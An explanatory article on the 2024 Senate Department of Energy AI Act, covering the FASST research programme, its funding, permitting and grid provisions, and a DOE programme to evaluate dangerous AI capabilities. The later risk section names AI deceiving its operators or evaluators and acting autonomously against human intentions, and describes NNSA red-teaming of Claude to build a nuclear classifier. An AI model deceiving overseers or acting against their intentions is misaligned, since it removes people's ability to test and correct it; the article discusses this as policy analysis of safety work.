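# The Department of Energy AI Act: the Manchin–Murkowski Senate Bill of 2024

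## Why two senators wanted the Energy Department to lead on AI

The Department of Energy AI Act was a United States Senate bill to give the Department of Energy (DOE) a central programme of AI research and a second programme to evaluate its dangers. Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced it on 10 July 2024, as S. 4664 of the 118th Congress. DOE had proposed the research programme to Congress the year before, under the name Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The Senate energy committee rewrote the bill in November 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

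### What the Energy Department has to do with AI

In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (2023), Turk told senators that DOE grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The project's civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, did both secret and open research, and DOE inherited both. The department now oversees 17 National Laboratories, including Argonne in Illinois, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Los Alamos in New Mexico. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the US nuclear stockpile. DOE is also the federal government's largest supporter of research in the physical sciences, as Manchin pointed out in *Chairman Manchin's Opening Statement During a Full Committee Hearing* (2023).

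Manchin and Murkowski made their case for the department's role in AI in the findings that open the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), as introduced. They cited over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the 17 laboratories. (The figure of 70,000 that both Manchin and Turk used elsewhere includes support staff.) They also cited 34 user facilities, which are large instruments, such as particle accelerators, that outside scientists can use and that produce great volumes of open data. The NNSA also has data on nuclear weapons that nobody outside government holds, and the classified and unclassified computers on which it simulates the stockpile. The senators called this mixture of open and secret data a "unique asset" for building advanced AI models.

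By Turk's count, DOE also ran four of the world's ten fastest openly benchmarked supercomputers in September 2023. The top machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge, had passed "exascale", a billion billion calculations per second, in May 2022. Training a large AI model, like running a supercomputer, takes many processors working together, and Turk credited DOE's exascale spending with the early development of critical components in the hardware that AI companies now use.

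A bill's findings are not binding, and sponsors write them to make a case. On computing, DOE's outside advisers were more pessimistic than the senators. Taylor reported in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (2023) that an advisory committee had concluded that year that US leadership in high-performance computing "has eroded" and that China had at least matched the US. The committee also described anxiety among staff about what would follow the $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, which was nearly finished, and warned that many might leave for private companies. The laboratories had a strong claim to a large AI programme, and they also needed one to help keep their staff after the exascale project ended.

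### How a bill becomes law, and where the money comes from

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and report it to the full Senate. If the Senate passes the bill, the House of Representatives must also pass it, the two chambers must agree on identical wording, and the president must sign it (or Congress must override a veto). Congress Docket's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) divides this process into seven steps, and S. 4664 reached the fourth, the full Senate. A bill lapses if it is unfinished when the two-year Congress ends.

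Congress funds programmes in two stages. An authorization creates a programme and permits spending on it up to a stated sum, and a separate law, called an appropriation, provides the money. S. 4664 as introduced was an authorization. Under its funding clause, $2.4 billion a year "is authorized to be appropriated" for five years. If the bill had passed in that form, DOE would have had new duties and deadlines at once, but no new money until the appropriations committees chose to provide some, and they could have provided less than the permitted sum or none.

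The annual defence authorization act works the same way. McGarry (2023), in *FY2023 National Defense Authorization Act*, describes it as policy legislation that also covers DOE's national security programmes. Congress had by then enacted one every year for 62 years, so legislators often attach smaller bills that would struggle to pass alone. DOE's existing AI programme became law this way, as section 5501 of the defence act for fiscal year 2021. According to a summary headed *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Research Program*, that section directs the secretary of energy to pursue AI that improves large simulations and the analysis of existing scientific datasets, with the laboratories expected to make their supercomputers available for it. The 2024 bill called for a programme "consistent with" section 5501. DOE could already do AI research without S. 4664, but the sponsors wanted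 a much larger effort under central direction.

### The laboratories make their pitch

The idea came from the laboratories. Over four years their staff held seven "town hall" meetings on AI, which drew more than 1,300 scientists and engineers from all 17 laboratories, over 30 universities and dozens of companies. *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023) describes the meetings, which Stevens, a computer scientist who directs computing research at Argonne, helped to organize. They led to a 200-page report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, which six laboratories published in mid-2023 (Turk dated it to May). Manchin said that Argonne, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley, Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge had been studying AI together.

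The report's organizers proposed six lines of work, which Taylor summarized that August. The most ambitious, which they thought hard enough to need a "moonshot", was to build foundation models for science and national security. These are large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Surrogate models were a nearer prospect. These AI systems learn from the output of a slow simulation, such as one of the oceans or of plasma in a fusion reactor, and then give similar answers using a fraction of the computing. The other proposals were to start from a desired property and find a material that has it, to tune particle accelerators in real time, to let robots run experiments, and to have AI write scientific software. The organizers also imagined AI-generated designs as a starting point for new nuclear weapons. They conceded that in all these areas researchers often cannot tell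 how an AI model reached its answer and so cannot easily validate it.

Stevens took the case to Congress on 26 July 2023, when he spoke at the last of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three all-Senate briefings on AI (Congressional Record, 2023). He told a DOE advisory committee that the request could be several times the scale of the exascale project, or more. He also said that DOE was probably not the right body to lead on monitoring and regulating AI.

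Funding was the plan's weak point from the start. Congress had just capped federal spending, and both chambers were proposing to cut DOE's advanced computing research by 5%, to a little over $1 billion. Dan Reed, who chaired the advisory committee, thought only an emergency appropriation outside the normal budget would work. Stevens hoped for a sequel to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized semiconductor factories. An authorization bill like the one Manchin and Murkowski later wrote could not solve this problem, though it could give appropriators a programme to fund.

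That summer's defence bills did not take up the laboratories' plan. *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023) lists the AI provisions in the House and Senate versions, including a competition to detect AI-generated media and rewards for finding flaws in models that the military uses. None of the listed provisions created an AI programme at DOE. In July the Senate voted 96 to 3 to add Manchin's amendment to its defence bill, but the amendment concerned the domestic production of nuclear fuel (energy committee, *Senate Agrees to Manchin's Bipartisan NDAA Amendment to Onshore Nuclear Fuel Production*, 2023). In the 2023 record, the AI bill's origins lie in the laboratories' report and the hearing that Manchin called to examine it.

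### The hearing of September 2023

Manchin, then a Democrat, chaired the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. Opening its hearing on AI on 7 September 2023, he argued that DOE already had the computers, data and people, and that Congress should build on them "rather than creating duplicate new programs at other agencies", according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. He cited as a precedent the exascale project, which the committee had authorized. China had led in supercomputing before the project, and the United States had since retaken the lead.

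Competition with China was another reason for urgency. Manchin compared an estimate that China would invest over $26 billion a year in AI by 2026 with current US government spending of about $3.3 billion. The comparison is shaky because it sets a forecast against a present-day figure. In written testimony to the same hearing, Stevens gave an estimate of $2 billion to $9 billion a year for China's public spending at the time, and warned that hard numbers were difficult to obtain. On those figures, China might have been spending anywhere from less than the US government to nearly three times as much.

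Turk then presented FASST to the committee as a "specific proposal" that DOE had drawn from the laboratories' report. In his written testimony, he argued that private companies could not do the job alone. Much of the information needed to assess nuclear or biological threats is classified, so a company cannot fully judge whether its model makes them worse. Companies also respond to their customers and have less reason to prevent harms to everyone else. They also faced rivals backed by the resources of a state. He wrote that the NNSA was already working with industry to analyse the output of AI models and develop safeguards against malicious use.

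Stevens addressed the objection that the government could simply buy GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He thought researchers should use commercial systems wherever those were the best tool. But he argued that DOE held thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had trained on, and that commercial systems would never learn it deeply. Running a power grid or a reactor requires models with known training data and checkable output, and weapons work requires models inside secure facilities. For all this he wanted an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His reasons support DOE's involvement more strongly than they support DOE building the models itself. A company with permission to use the data could train on it, and a secure facility can house a purchased model. Stevens's proposed "AI research clusters" left room for this, since they would be partnerships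 with companies and universities.

The senators asked about several subjects that the bill later covered. Manchin described an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and named companies unlikely to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University cautioned that getting from a genetic sequence to a large-scale attack would take a great deal more biology. Stevens replied that more than 1,000 language models were in circulation in the United States alone, too many for people to check by hand, so DOE would have to test them using supercomputers and other AI systems. Stevens said DOE would also have to fund basic research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The bill's AI risk program, which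 would evaluate and mitigate such dangers, includes much of this work. Senator Angus King of Maine asked whether AI could shorten the queues of power plants waiting to connect to the grid, and the bill has a section on that too.

John Barrasso of Wyoming, the senior Republican on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, supported DOE's work on AI but spent most of his time on espionage. He said that as of 2021, over 4,000 Chinese nationals who were not US residents worked at the National Laboratories. He acknowledged that many wanted to collaborate in good faith but argued that Beijing could still coerce them through their families, according to his remarks, published by the committee as *Barrasso* (2023). He asked Turk whether the benefit of their work outweighed the documented risks. Turk listed safeguards: a ban on laboratory staff joining foreign talent-recruitment schemes,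 extra restrictions in six sensitive fields, including AI, and counterintelligence officers covering every laboratory. Stevens added that over 60% of computer science graduate students in the country were foreign-born, and that the AI workforce would not function without them. The disagreement continued after the hearing, and the committee's November 2024 rewrite of the bill included a provision on foreign visitors to the laboratories.

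### From executive order to bill

President Joe Biden gave DOE a formal part in AI policy before Congress did. Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register on 1 November 2023, dealt with the safe and secure development of AI across the government. According to the bill's findings, section 4.1(b) of the order made the secretary of energy responsible for leading work on testbeds (facilities or software environments for testing a technology), national security protections and the assessment of AI applications. By the end of that year DOE also had an Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, whose director testified before a House committee (Fu, 2023, *Testimony of Helena Fu*). A later president can cancel an executive order, and a secretary can usually close an office that no statute requires. Manchin and Murkowski proposed to write the office, the testbeds and FASST into law.

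They introduced the bill ten months after the hearing. Manchin had by then left the Democratic Party and become an independent, but he still chaired the energy committee. The Senate referred the bill to that committee the same day. Axios saw it as a candidate for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress, when leaders often bundle leftover bills. Divyansh Kaushik, by then at American Policy Ventures, told Axios that if Congress was going to invest so much in AI at DOE, it would help if the laboratories talked to each other.

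Manchin's argument had hardly changed since the hearing. In a release from Senator Lisa Murkowski's office, *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), he said the country had to act before its adversaries did, and that using the existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would protect taxpayers and save time. The release also shows Stevens's influence. Its description of a promised "network of AI research clusters" built on DOE's ecosystem of computing capabilities and research facilities closely follows the wording of his testimony.

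Murkowski's reasons concerned Alaska, where she hoped AI would speed up permits for large energy and critical-mineral projects. She had raised this use with Turk at the hearing, where she also warned him that an AI system is only as good as its data and that the government had never finished even basic mapping of her state. Turk acknowledged the gap and promised to keep working on it. The permitting section of the introduced bill would have had DOE mine the records of past environmental reviews and build tools for drafting new ones, but it didn't provide for new mapping.

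## The FASST research programme and its cost

DOE publicly announced FASST two months before Manchin and Murkowski filed their bill. Turk presented it on 7 May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington, where he asked the audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). On 16 July, six days after the bill was filed, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm released a road map for the initiative. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a plan to prepare data from DOE's user facilities for AI training, build more energy-efficient AI supercomputers and develop foundation models for science and energy. The announcement contained no budget or deadlines.

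### What a statute would have added

DOE could start on parts of this plan without new legislation. Its budget request for fiscal year 2025 already sought money for tools to build scientific foundation models and for partnerships to use them (Department of Energy, 2024). But *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024) reported that the full initiative needed millions or even billions of dollars from Congress in an election year. In a September briefing, DOE still called FASST "a proposed initiative" and was collecting public comments on it until 11 November (Department of Energy, 2024).

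Section 4 of the Senate bill, as introduced on 10 July 2024, would have required the secretary of energy to carry out the FASST proposal, so a later secretary could not lawfully have dropped it. The secretary would have had 180 days to establish a "centralized AI program" and would have had to report to Congress every year on its progress and spending. The bill also set minimums that were not in the road map announcement, including eight research centres and 500 new researchers.

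The sponsors stayed close to the laboratories' ideas. They divided the programme into training data, computing, models and applications. *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Stevens's slides from spring 2024, had shown FASST with the same four layers. The bill as introduced also required a strategic plan consistent with two laboratory workshop reports, the 2023 report on AI for science, energy and security and a 2024 report called *AI for Energy*. The laboratories would have strongly influenced the design of a programme that would also fund them.

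### Data, computing, models and applications

Under the data component, DOE would have collected and organized its scientific results for training AI models, and written a plan for the secure use of classified and unclassified data. It would also have worked with outside organizations to obtain important datasets it lacked. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told the Senate energy committee on 12 September 2024 that the data work was the most important part of FASST, though not the most exciting. People have to organize data, and sometimes label it, before a model can learn from it, and he thought many underestimated the work. His testimony appears in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025).

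Stevens's planning target was 1,000 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes) over five years, from fields such as fusion, climate and biology. He estimated that GPT-4 had trained on about 15 trillion. He warned that late data would delay everything else in the programme. These were one laboratory scientist's targets, not DOE policy, and the bill contained no such numbers.

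The bill as introduced required DOE to deploy classified and unclassified supercomputers, screen the suppliers, and develop hardware and software that use less energy. DOE would also have built testbeds for new AI technology, which the sponsors defined to include hardware and sites in the field. Stevens thought that within a few years DOE would need ten times the AI computing power of its exascale machines to train models, and as much again to run them. Without new machines, AI training would have displaced other research from the existing supercomputers.

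DOE would have had three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models, some for open science and some for national security. The same component included AI defences against threats to critical infrastructure, and research on safety and alignment. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told the September hearing that companies train chatbots on text from the whole internet, while DOE would train its scientific models on scientific data of known origin so that they could follow the laws of physics or biology. She thought this mattered most for uses such as running the power grid, where an error could cause a blackout. Stevens listed eleven candidate models. Most covered a single field, such as materials, nuclear security or carbon management, but one would draw on the scientific literature and coordinate the others.

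The last component was to adapt these general models to particular problems, usually by training them further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. DOE would have done this with companies, universities, other agencies and friendly international organizations. At the hearing, a few weeks after a deadly landslide in her home town of Ketchikan, Murkowski asked what AI could do about disasters. Gleason described an Oak Ridge project that maps buildings around the world from satellite images. After a disaster, emergency services can compare new images with the old ones to decide where to send help. Oak Ridge was already doing this without FASST, so the bill would have added many more such projects and better models to base them on. Stevens hoped for 60 applications by fiscal year 2030.

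### Centres, shared tools and researchers

Much of the work would have taken place in new AI Research and Development Centers. The bill would have required DOE to create at least eight, each inside a National Laboratory, through a competition judged on scientific merit. Each director would have been an employee of the host laboratory, but the teams would have included people from universities and industry. Each centre would have chosen one central research goal and drawn up a technical road map to reach it within seven years. The secretary would have had to settle conflicts between centres and limit duplication. Stevens's plan was similar in size, with six "hubs" in fiscal year 2026 and twelve from 2028.

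The Energy Sciences Coalition's *Statement in Support of the Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) justifies this structure on the grounds that DOE had used large centres before to integrate and test new technologies, and that such centres complement the work of individual researchers and small groups.

DOE would also have maintained shared resources that no single centre or university could easily provide for itself. These included datasets, supercomputers, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and tools for inverse design, the search for a material with a desired property. They also included "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures told the September hearing that laboratory work had changed little since the industrial revolution. He said Pacific Northwest National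 Laboratory was working on "cloud labs", which could run automated experiments faster, more precisely and in greater numbers.

The introduced text required DOE to "hire and train not fewer than 500 new researchers", with particular attention to groups underrepresented in AI. DOE would have offered grants and research opportunities and helped universities and community colleges set up new degrees. That minimum was modest compared with the 2,000 full-time staff Stevens estimated FASST would need. His slides list 327 people who worked on a single family of models, Meta's Llama 3.

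Recruiting AI specialists would have been difficult at government pay. Fu acknowledged that companies were paying "quite a lot more" than the laboratories. Gleason said Oak Ridge lost many people to US industry, though he could not think of any who had left for another country. Both said the people who stay are attached to the laboratories' mission, and Fu added that the unusual facilities also attract talent. Kaushik compared a laboratory without top researchers to a restaurant with fancy knives and no great chefs. The bill would have funded more training and posts, but it contained no special pay scale for AI specialists.

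### How the $12 billion divides

The introduced text authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. One year of FASST would have cost more than the entire $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project.

The bill fixed the purpose of only a small part of this money. Each centre was to receive at least $30 million a year, so eight centres would have taken at least $240 million, or 10% of the annual sum. At least 10% also had to go to education and training. (Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* describes this as 10% of each centre's money, which at the minimum funding would have been $24 million a year across eight centres. The bill applied the rule to the whole sum.) If DOE kept the two minimums separate, it could have divided up to 80%, or $1.92 billion a year, among the four components, the shared resources and the AI risk program.

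| Use of the money, introduced text | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight centres at the minimum of $30 million | $240 million | 10% |
| Education and training, minimum | $240 million | 10% |
| No set use | up to $1.92 billion | up to 80% |
| Total | $2.4 billion | 100% |

This freedom depended on full funding. The training money was a percentage of the budget and would have shrunk with it, but the minimum for each centre was a fixed sum. If Congress had provided only $455 million, the amount Axios reported from the president's budget request, eight centres would have taken 53% of the money and training 10%, leaving about $170 million for everything else, including new supercomputers.

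The authorization was also too short for the centres. It covered only the five years after enactment, but their awards would have lasted five to seven years, with a possible renewal for five more. Because DOE would first have needed time to set up the programme and hold the competition, even the shortest awards would probably have outlasted the authorization. A later Congress would have had to decide whether to continue funding them.

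Planners at the laboratories had a more detailed breakdown in mind. *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie, 2025), a presentation by a department head at Brookhaven National Laboratory, included annual sums of $700 million, $1 billion, $500 million and $200 million for the four components. These add up to exactly $2.4 billion, so the centres and the training would have had to draw on the same sums. Hoisie gave the presentation on 23 January 2025, after the bill had lapsed, and a later slide has question marks in place of the sums.

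### Permits, the power grid and data centres

Sections 5 to 8 of the introduced text dealt with energy policy and the organization of DOE. The text authorized the $2.4 billion only for section 4 and set no specific amount for the duties in sections 5 to 8.

The permitting section would have given DOE 180 days to start a programme that used AI to speed up federal reviews of energy and critical-mineral projects. Its tools would have checked whether applications were complete, turned map data into rough drafts of environmental documents, and searched past decisions for kinds of project that could safely skip a full review. DOE had already begun some of this work, so here too the bill would have put existing work on a legal footing. Fu said in September that DOE was running a pilot with the 13 agencies on the federal permitting council and had converted millions of pages of old reviews into a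 form that AI developers could use.

The grid section concerned the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission of electricity between states. New power plants must wait for transmission companies to study their effect on the grid before they can connect. Manchin told the September hearing that plants with a combined capacity of 2.6 million megawatts were waiting an average of five years. The bill would have given FERC 18 months to begin writing a rule that required transmission companies to use AI or other automation, where appropriate, to process connection requests faster, but it set no deadline for finishing the rule. Faster studies would not have relieved the shortage of power lines. King argued at the hearing that new generation would be of little use without more transmission, which he and Manchin hoped to get from a separate permitting bill.

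DOE would also have had a year to report to Congress on the growth of data centres and their demand for power. The report was to recommend ways to make them more efficient and to keep them from moving abroad. Utility Dive cited a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that data centres could use 9% of US electricity by 2030, about double their share in 2024. This national figure does not show local shortages, such as in Virginia, where a news report cited by Kaushik said large data centres faced a delay of about seven years in connecting to the grid.

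Finally, the bill would have written DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technology into law, under the department's under secretary for science and innovation and with a director appointed by the secretary. The office would have covered AI, biotechnology, advanced manufacturing and other technologies. It would have looked for gaps in US capabilities and helped DOE respond quickly when a new technology took the country by surprise. Within 180 days, and then every two years, the secretary would have sent Congress an assessment of DOE's work on these technologies. The first assessment had to include planned spending on each technology for the next five years. DOE already had an office of nearly the same name, so the bill would mainly have made it permanent and required regular reports to Congress.

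### Was it worth the money?

Many of the organizations likely to benefit from the bill supported it. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents universities, scientific societies, laboratory contractors and companies such as IBM, endorsed the full $12 billion and the 10% for training on 30 July 2024. Manchin entered into the hearing record a letter of support from the hardware companies AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 information and software companies, called itself an early endorser of the Senate bill and its House counterpart, H.R. 9671. These endorsements show that DOE would have had willing partners, but they are weak evidence that $12 billion was the right amount, because the supporters or their members could expect to sell to the programme or receive grants from it.

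Manchin gave no estimate of how much using existing laboratories would save, and the programme would still have had to buy a great deal of new equipment. He also worried about duplication, and at the September hearing he asked the witnesses whether Congress had paid the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, to recreate what DOE already had. Fu disagreed, saying that NSF trains people and gives grants across the country, while DOE brings large teams and facilities to bear on specific problems. DOE had extended the life of its Summit supercomputer to support an NSF-led pilot that gives researchers access to AI computing. Gleason and Kaushik agreed that the roles were different. However, no one from NSF testified, and the bill's plans for university degrees and student training were close to the work that Fu had described as NSF's.

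The case for spending so much rested heavily on China. Manchin displayed a chart showing that China had 37% of high-quality AI research papers and the United States 13%. He used papers because the US government did not trust China's spending figures. He then described the chart as a measure of capability, but Kaushik pointed out later in the hearing that papers mostly show who leads in basic research. Kaushik added that American companies were "undisputedly in the lead" on the most capable models, though Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were becoming competitive. The chart was therefore better evidence for spending on public research than for the claim that the country was losing the AI race.

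Kaushik worried that the budget might be too small. In May he had told Axios that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years, and a former congressional staff member whom the laboratories had briefed said the laboratories had discussed support on that level. By that standard, even the bill's $12 billion was at the low end. Kaushik also warned that an AI model trained on classified data and kept only at DOE could become "a single point of attack". An intruder who reached the model might extract secrets that had previously been kept in many separate places. The bill as introduced required "robust cybersecurity measures" in all the AI work but left the details to DOE.

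Barrasso doubted that DOE could keep the results of the research from China. He cited a 2022 report by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, on the Chinese Communist Party's targeting of more than 160 Chinese nationals who had worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. Some of them later helped to advance military technology in China. In reply, Fu listed much the same safeguards as Turk had in 2023. Kaushik favoured stricter rules but credited DOE with being ahead of other agencies. He thought existing policies gave too little protection to joint projects with companies. This mattered for FASST because, under the bill, DOE was to seek private partners for all four components.

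The most detailed criticism of DOE's fitness for the work came from Lockwood, a former laboratory employee who had moved to the AI infrastructure industry. *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or* (Lockwood, 2024) argued that DOE had once set the direction of supercomputing but was now trying to join an effort already under way. Four customers accounted for almost half of the quarterly revenue of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and each bought more than DOE's computing programmes could afford. Lockwood also disputed Turk's 2023 claim to the Senate that DOE's supercomputers had helped to create today's AI hardware, noting that DOE did not mention Nvidia's specialized AI circuits when it launched Summit, one of the first machines to contain them. This is weak evidence, since a press release is a poor guide to who influenced a chip's design.

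Lockwood made a stronger case about speed. Oak Ridge's Frontier came about four years after Summit, while Microsoft made a similar jump in computing power in less than two. He also noted that the AI company xAI and Nvidia had taken an exascale machine from its first rack to its first job in under three weeks, whereas Frontier took four years from the request for bids to its first appearance in the world rankings. The second comparison is unfair to DOE because it compares installation alone with a whole procurement. Lockwood blamed long reviews and a low tolerance for risk, which the bill would not have changed.

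Lockwood thought it would be a mistake for DOE to train the largest models. Meta had spent 54 days training a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The same job would have taken three to six months on Frontier and left no time for other science. Gleason told senators that Oak Ridge, AMD and Microsoft had developed software that could train a trillion-parameter model on Frontier. That addresses whether DOE could train such a model, but not Lockwood's objection that the training would displace other research. Stevens's separate training machines would have solved that problem, at considerable extra cost.

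Lockwood and DOE were closer on the value of the department's data. He noted that in presentations, the laboratories often promised trillion-parameter models and then cited successes with scientific models of a few billion parameters, which researchers can train in hours. He recommended that DOE concentrate on the smaller models, using its own data and expertise with help from commercial models. Fu had similarly told Axios that FASST would address problems that companies would not or could not invest in. The bill as introduced allowed for both large and small models. Models of a few billion parameters were too small to meet its definition of a foundation model, but DOE could have built them as "other AI technologies".

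By January 2025 some planners envisaged a larger role for commercial models. Hoisie outlined a "FASST 2.0" in which DOE's scientists would have first-class access to the leading models, and DOE would test those models on its own research problems to help decide what to invest in. The first trial, of an OpenAI model, was due on 28 February at an event called the 1,000 Scientists Jam Session.

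## The programme to evaluate dangerous AI capabilities

DOE would have had to test AI models for danger as well as for their usefulness to science. Section 4(c) of the bill, as the U.S. Senate first printed it in July 2024, required the secretary of energy to run "a comprehensive program to evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks" of AI systems. The sponsors called this the AI risk program and made it part of FASST. The secretary would have had to consult five officials, none of whom would have had a veto: the secretaries of homeland security, defense and commerce, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's secret networks.

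Section 4(c) specifically required only one product, a taxonomy, or organized list, of the AI risks that bear on DOE's missions. The list had to include at least seven AI capabilities.

### The risks on the list

The first capability listed was generating information "at a given classification level". A model might do this even with no secrets in its training data, by combining public documents into something the government would classify. The second covered nuclear weapons information. The third covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. The fourth was helping with malware and other cyber threats serious enough to endanger national security.

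These four overlap, since a bomb design could fall under any of the first three. All four concern people misusing a model, and an evaluator can approach them in much the same way, by estimating how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it.

The fifth risk, that AI would undermine public trust "in the use of artificial intelligence technologies or in national security", is much harder to evaluate. Trust depends on how people react, so a tester cannot detect a loss of trust by examining a model. Read literally, the entry could cover an AI system that accurately described the failures of other AI systems.

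The last two concerned the model's own behaviour. One was the ability to deceive a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise to work against the operator's goals. The other was the ability to act with little or no human intervention in ways that conflict with human intentions. Deception is especially hard to evaluate because a model that can deceive its operator may also be able to deceive its evaluators.

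The reported text of November 2024, which the Senate printed after the committee's rewrite, added two more entries. One was vulnerability to "data compromise by malicious cyber actors", in which the AI system is the target of an attack. This made sense for a department that planned to train models on classified data. The other was vulnerability to any "emerging or unforeseen risk" that the secretary identified, which added little because the secretary could already go beyond the minimum list. The committee also extended the taxonomy from AI systems to datasets and broadened the third entry to include "other economic, security, or energy threats", which could cover almost any serious harm to the economy.

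### No power over companies

In both versions, section 4(c) gave DOE no authority over the companies whose models it would study, so DOE could not have demanded access to a private model or required a developer to get a licence. The section set no level of danger at which DOE or a company had to act, and no deadline for the taxonomy, although DOE had 180 days to establish FASST as a whole. The AI risk program had no budget of its own. Under the introduced text, it would have competed for a share of the $2.4 billion a year, without the guaranteed minimum that each research centre had. The reported text authorized no specific sum for any of section 4. The annual report to Congress would have covered the AI risk program too.

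DOE would therefore have had to persuade companies to take part. There is good evidence that this can work for nuclear risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the NNSA in April 2024. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* gives much the same reason for this as Turk had in 2023, that a private company cannot easily judge nuclear risk alone. NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude, or trying to draw dangerous output from it, in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy or medicine, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

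The result was a classifier, a program that works much like a spam filter. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries in tests and raised no false alarms. These results are encouraging, though test conversations are a limited guide to what a determined person would try. DOE achieved this without section 4(c) or any power to compel.

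A light design has other advantages. A company that fears a penalty may show the government only what the law requires, and DOE wanted the same companies as partners throughout FASST. Tests for many of these risks were immature in 2024, so a danger threshold written into law might have locked in the wrong measure for years. If DOE had collected the inner workings of many companies' models, it would have become a target for spies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the same concern about a later federal testing scheme.

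The main argument against a light design is that a voluntary programme covers only companies that agree to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary testing may leave gaps if major developers decline or if the review is too short. The least careful company may also be the least likely to volunteer. Even a willing company's participation can end for unrelated reasons. In 2026 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, and DOE began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Section 4(c) would have required DOE to maintain a programme but could not have ensured that any particular company stayed in it.

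DOE would also have had a conflict of interest, because the secretary would have been responsible both for producing excellent AI models and for judging how dangerous they were. The bill required no outside assessor.

On balance, the light, voluntary design suited nuclear risk better than the other risks on the list, although nuclear risk already had the strongest protections of other kinds. AI companies have their own reasons to cooperate with the NNSA because it has secret knowledge that they need and cannot get elsewhere, whereas they can hire many of the experts in biology and cybersecurity themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) says that physical barriers and mature security systems already limit the nuclear danger from AI, which is less true of the other two fields. The forum is an association of AI companies and has an interest in reassuring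 people, but the point about physical barriers is sound, since a weapon needs nuclear material that is very hard to obtain.

### Research on making AI safe

Section 4 of the bill also required DOE to start research within three years on AI risks, reliability, trustworthiness and alignment, with shared data platforms for both secret and open work.

The bill defined alignment as a field of safety research that aims to make AI systems behave "in line with human intentions". This fits the entries on deception and autonomous action well, but it would help much less with those on weapons and malware, because a model that follows a terrorist's intentions is still dangerous. For weapons and malware, DOE would have needed safeguards such as the nuclear classifier.

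The bill also required DOE to research and deploy "counter-adversarial" AI, meaning systems that predict, prevent and respond to threats. The introduced text listed threats to critical infrastructure, energy security and nuclear nonproliferation, as well as biological and chemical threats, and the committee added cyber threats. DOE also had to develop ways for companies and other agencies to release open scientific models responsibly and keep classified ones secure. The reported text extended this duty to cover operating and managing open models as well as releasing them. The bill did not require companies to use any of these methods.

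### Definitions that do not fit the programme

Under both versions, a "foundation model" had to meet five conditions. It had to:

- be trained on broad data;
- generally use self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the data instead of relying on human labels;
- have at least tens of billions of parameters;
- be applicable in a wide range of contexts;
- perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

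The last condition is a problem because the bill also ordered DOE to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models" for open science. Read literally, the bill required DOE to build models capable of seriously dangerous tasks, and a large materials science model that could do no such harm would not have counted. The sponsors probably did not intend this. The wording closely follows the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110, which used it to single out risky models for reporting. Manchin and Murkowski dropped "dual-use" and applied the definition to models they wanted DOE to build. The error would probably have done little harm in practice, since DOE could also build "other AI technologies", but the committee did not correct it.

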